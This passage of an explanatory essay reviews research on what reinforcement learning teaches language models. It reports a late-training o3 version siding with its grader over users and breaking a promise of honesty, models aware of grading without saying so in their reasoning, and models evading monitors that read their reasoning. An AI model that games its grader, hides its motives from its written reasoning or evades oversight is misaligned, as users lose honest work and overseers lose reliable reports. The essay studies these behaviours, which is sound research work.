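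The generalisation gap also becomes harder to interpret. Before training, the 7B model scored 26.6 in ALFWorld and averaged 40.1 in the other four environments, a gap of −13.5. After training in ALFWorld, it scored 92.0 there and averaged 43.2 elsewhere, a gap of 48.8. The gap grew by 62 points even though the model improved slightly in the other environments. A gap that large would suggest that a game agent trained from scratch had learned little of general use, but here it mostly reflects how much the model had to learn about ALFWorld.

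Pretraining also gives the model skills that reinforcement learning in one environment can damage, as the drop on WebShop shows. A game agent's first training environment can't make it worse at other games, since it couldn't play them anyway.

A pretrained model can start learning where an untrained agent would get stuck, as agents did in the safe version of Kangaroo. If a language model already succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, GRPO has successes to reinforce from the start of training.

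### Pleasing the grader

In language-model training, the reward usually comes from a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's output, for example by running tests on a program the model has written. Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model may have been pretrained on text about graders and can reason about which outputs will score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in one training run, satisfied the grader instead of the user.

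That case was hand-picked, and asking a model directly is a poor way to measure the tendency. A capable model may recognise the question as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties preferred. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the model had no example to copy.

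Their first attempts failed because they changed only one belief at a time. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, it may infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. So the researchers trained two copies. One learned that the grader preferred a feature $f$ and the users or developers preferred the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. With $R$ as the share of outputs that contain $f$, the measure is

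$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants the alternative})$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit prevents a feature that is already very common or very rare from looking immovable. To check the method, they applied it to three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programs, it identified the right party each time.

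They then tested versions of o3 from different points in a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
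| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests with neutral choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also sided with the grader more often on average as training went on, although the trend differed between tests. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two parties.

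This is a good experiment because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect, much as moving the coin did for CoinRun. However, all the o3 results come from one training run, and the versions tested are not the o3 that the public used. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break fewer promises, probably because the documents repeatedly mentioned honesty.

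### Why variety may not teach the intended goal

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels made agents miss it far less often, because running right no longer always earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may not work against reward-seeking. The grader determines the reward in every environment, so a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement never loses reward by following it. It loses reward only when it predicts wrongly, and more training may teach it to predict better.

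*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more variety could even make the problem worse. The post uses a toy mathematical model to work out when training favours reasoning about reward.

Suppose, for example, that training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 100 times if the attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, but only once if they are spread evenly over 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced 1,000 times in either case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives much the same reason for expecting training to favor widely applicable habits of thought.

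In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. With both quantities plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

A trait can also spread without being useful. Let $s$ be 1 for an output that shows some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $w$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Because $w$ averages 1 over the old outputs, the change in the trait's frequency is

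$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[ws] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If four outputs are equally likely, only the first two show the trait, and an update multiplies the four probabilities by 1.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, the trait's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The result is the same whether the trait earned the reward or merely tended to occur in outputs that did. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small artificial policy in which a trait was correlated with the quality of the actions but played no part in the reward. The equation tracked the trait's frequency very closely. In a case this simple, that follows from the algebra, so the equation is more useful for measuring what training did than for predicting what it will do.

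The argument about variety is incomplete. Honestly trying to do what the user asked also works in most environments, so varied training should favour that over narrow tricks too. Which of the two general strategies becomes more common presumably depends on how common each was after pretraining and how often graders reward something users don't want. The o3 results don't settle this, because they compare shorter and longer training, not narrower and more varied training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

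### What changes inside the model

Behavioural tests like these don't examine what happens inside the model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the residual stream of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model while it trained on maths problems. The residual stream is a list of 1,536 numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to.

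Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the 1,536 numbers as a list of 12,288 features, of which at most 32 can be active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}_{32}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity, rescaled to a standard size, and TopK keeps the 32 highest feature scores and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, the pattern of 1,536 numbers that the feature contributes when active. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, much as they named CoinRun features from image patches.

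Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on combined activity from 13 stages of training, from the original model to step 600, and then froze it. This let them measure how much each feature's average activity had changed since the start. If they had trained a new autoencoder for each stage, feature 500 in one would have been unrelated to feature 500 in the next.

The changes were small and gradual, and they were larger near the output. Most of the substantial changes involved about ten features. The features that became more active responded to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, while those that became less active responded more to the objects and units in the problem.

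This makes sense given the reward, which the model earned only if its answer was both correct and in the required format. Du and colleagues scored the two requirements separately. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activity, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Correct and in format | Correct in any format | In format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
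| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the improvement came from presenting answers in a form that the grader accepted. The margins of error imply that the test had about 120 problems, too few to show whether the model also got better at maths. The paper's abstract reports that adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain, although in these figures the edited model scored slightly higher than the trained one.

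Longer training did seem to improve the model's maths. After 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But the model may already have been capable of much of this. For a related maths model, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that the original version got wrong and the trained version got right. When they ran the original version 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

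They also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only a small part of the improvement from training. The cheese vector in the maze network also worked in only one direction. In both cases, the behaviour depended on what was edited but also required something else.

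One heavily trained model overfitted in a familiar way, presumably by memorising the answers to its training problems. Its average response to those problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, just the answer in the right format, and it kept earning high reward, which only correct answers received. On new problems, it still wrote out solutions of normal length.

The autoencoder left about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and other autoencoder designs found only partly similar features. The strengthened features looked alike in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but experiments that removed features from those models were inconclusive. These results all come from maths problems, so they don't show what changes when a model learns to shop or write software over many steps. They also don't test the diversity hypothesis, which would require comparing models trained on narrower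 and wider ranges of tasks.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reached a compatible conclusion by studying the weights. They split each table of weight changes into simpler parts and found that keeping only the strongest part of each table recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Such a change is mathematically simple but can still be hard to interpret, because a single part can affect every weight in the table.

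### Can people just read the reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which no CoinRun agent could do. This text is better evidence of why the model acted than an explanation written afterwards, because the reasoning becomes part of the model's input and can affect what it does next. But the text may omit some of what affected the decision.

In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the two versions of o3 discussed their graders in 30 to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's findings on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that read Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader,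 and pushing the model's activity away from it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Researchers used the same kind of check on the maze and Sokoban networks, and it can reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out.

Written reasoning is still useful to people who monitor these models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), thezvi notes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor that reads this reasoning, but it then does worse on hard tasks. A monitor may therefore be more dependable when the model needs many written steps to solve a problem than when it can decide on a shortcut in a few words.
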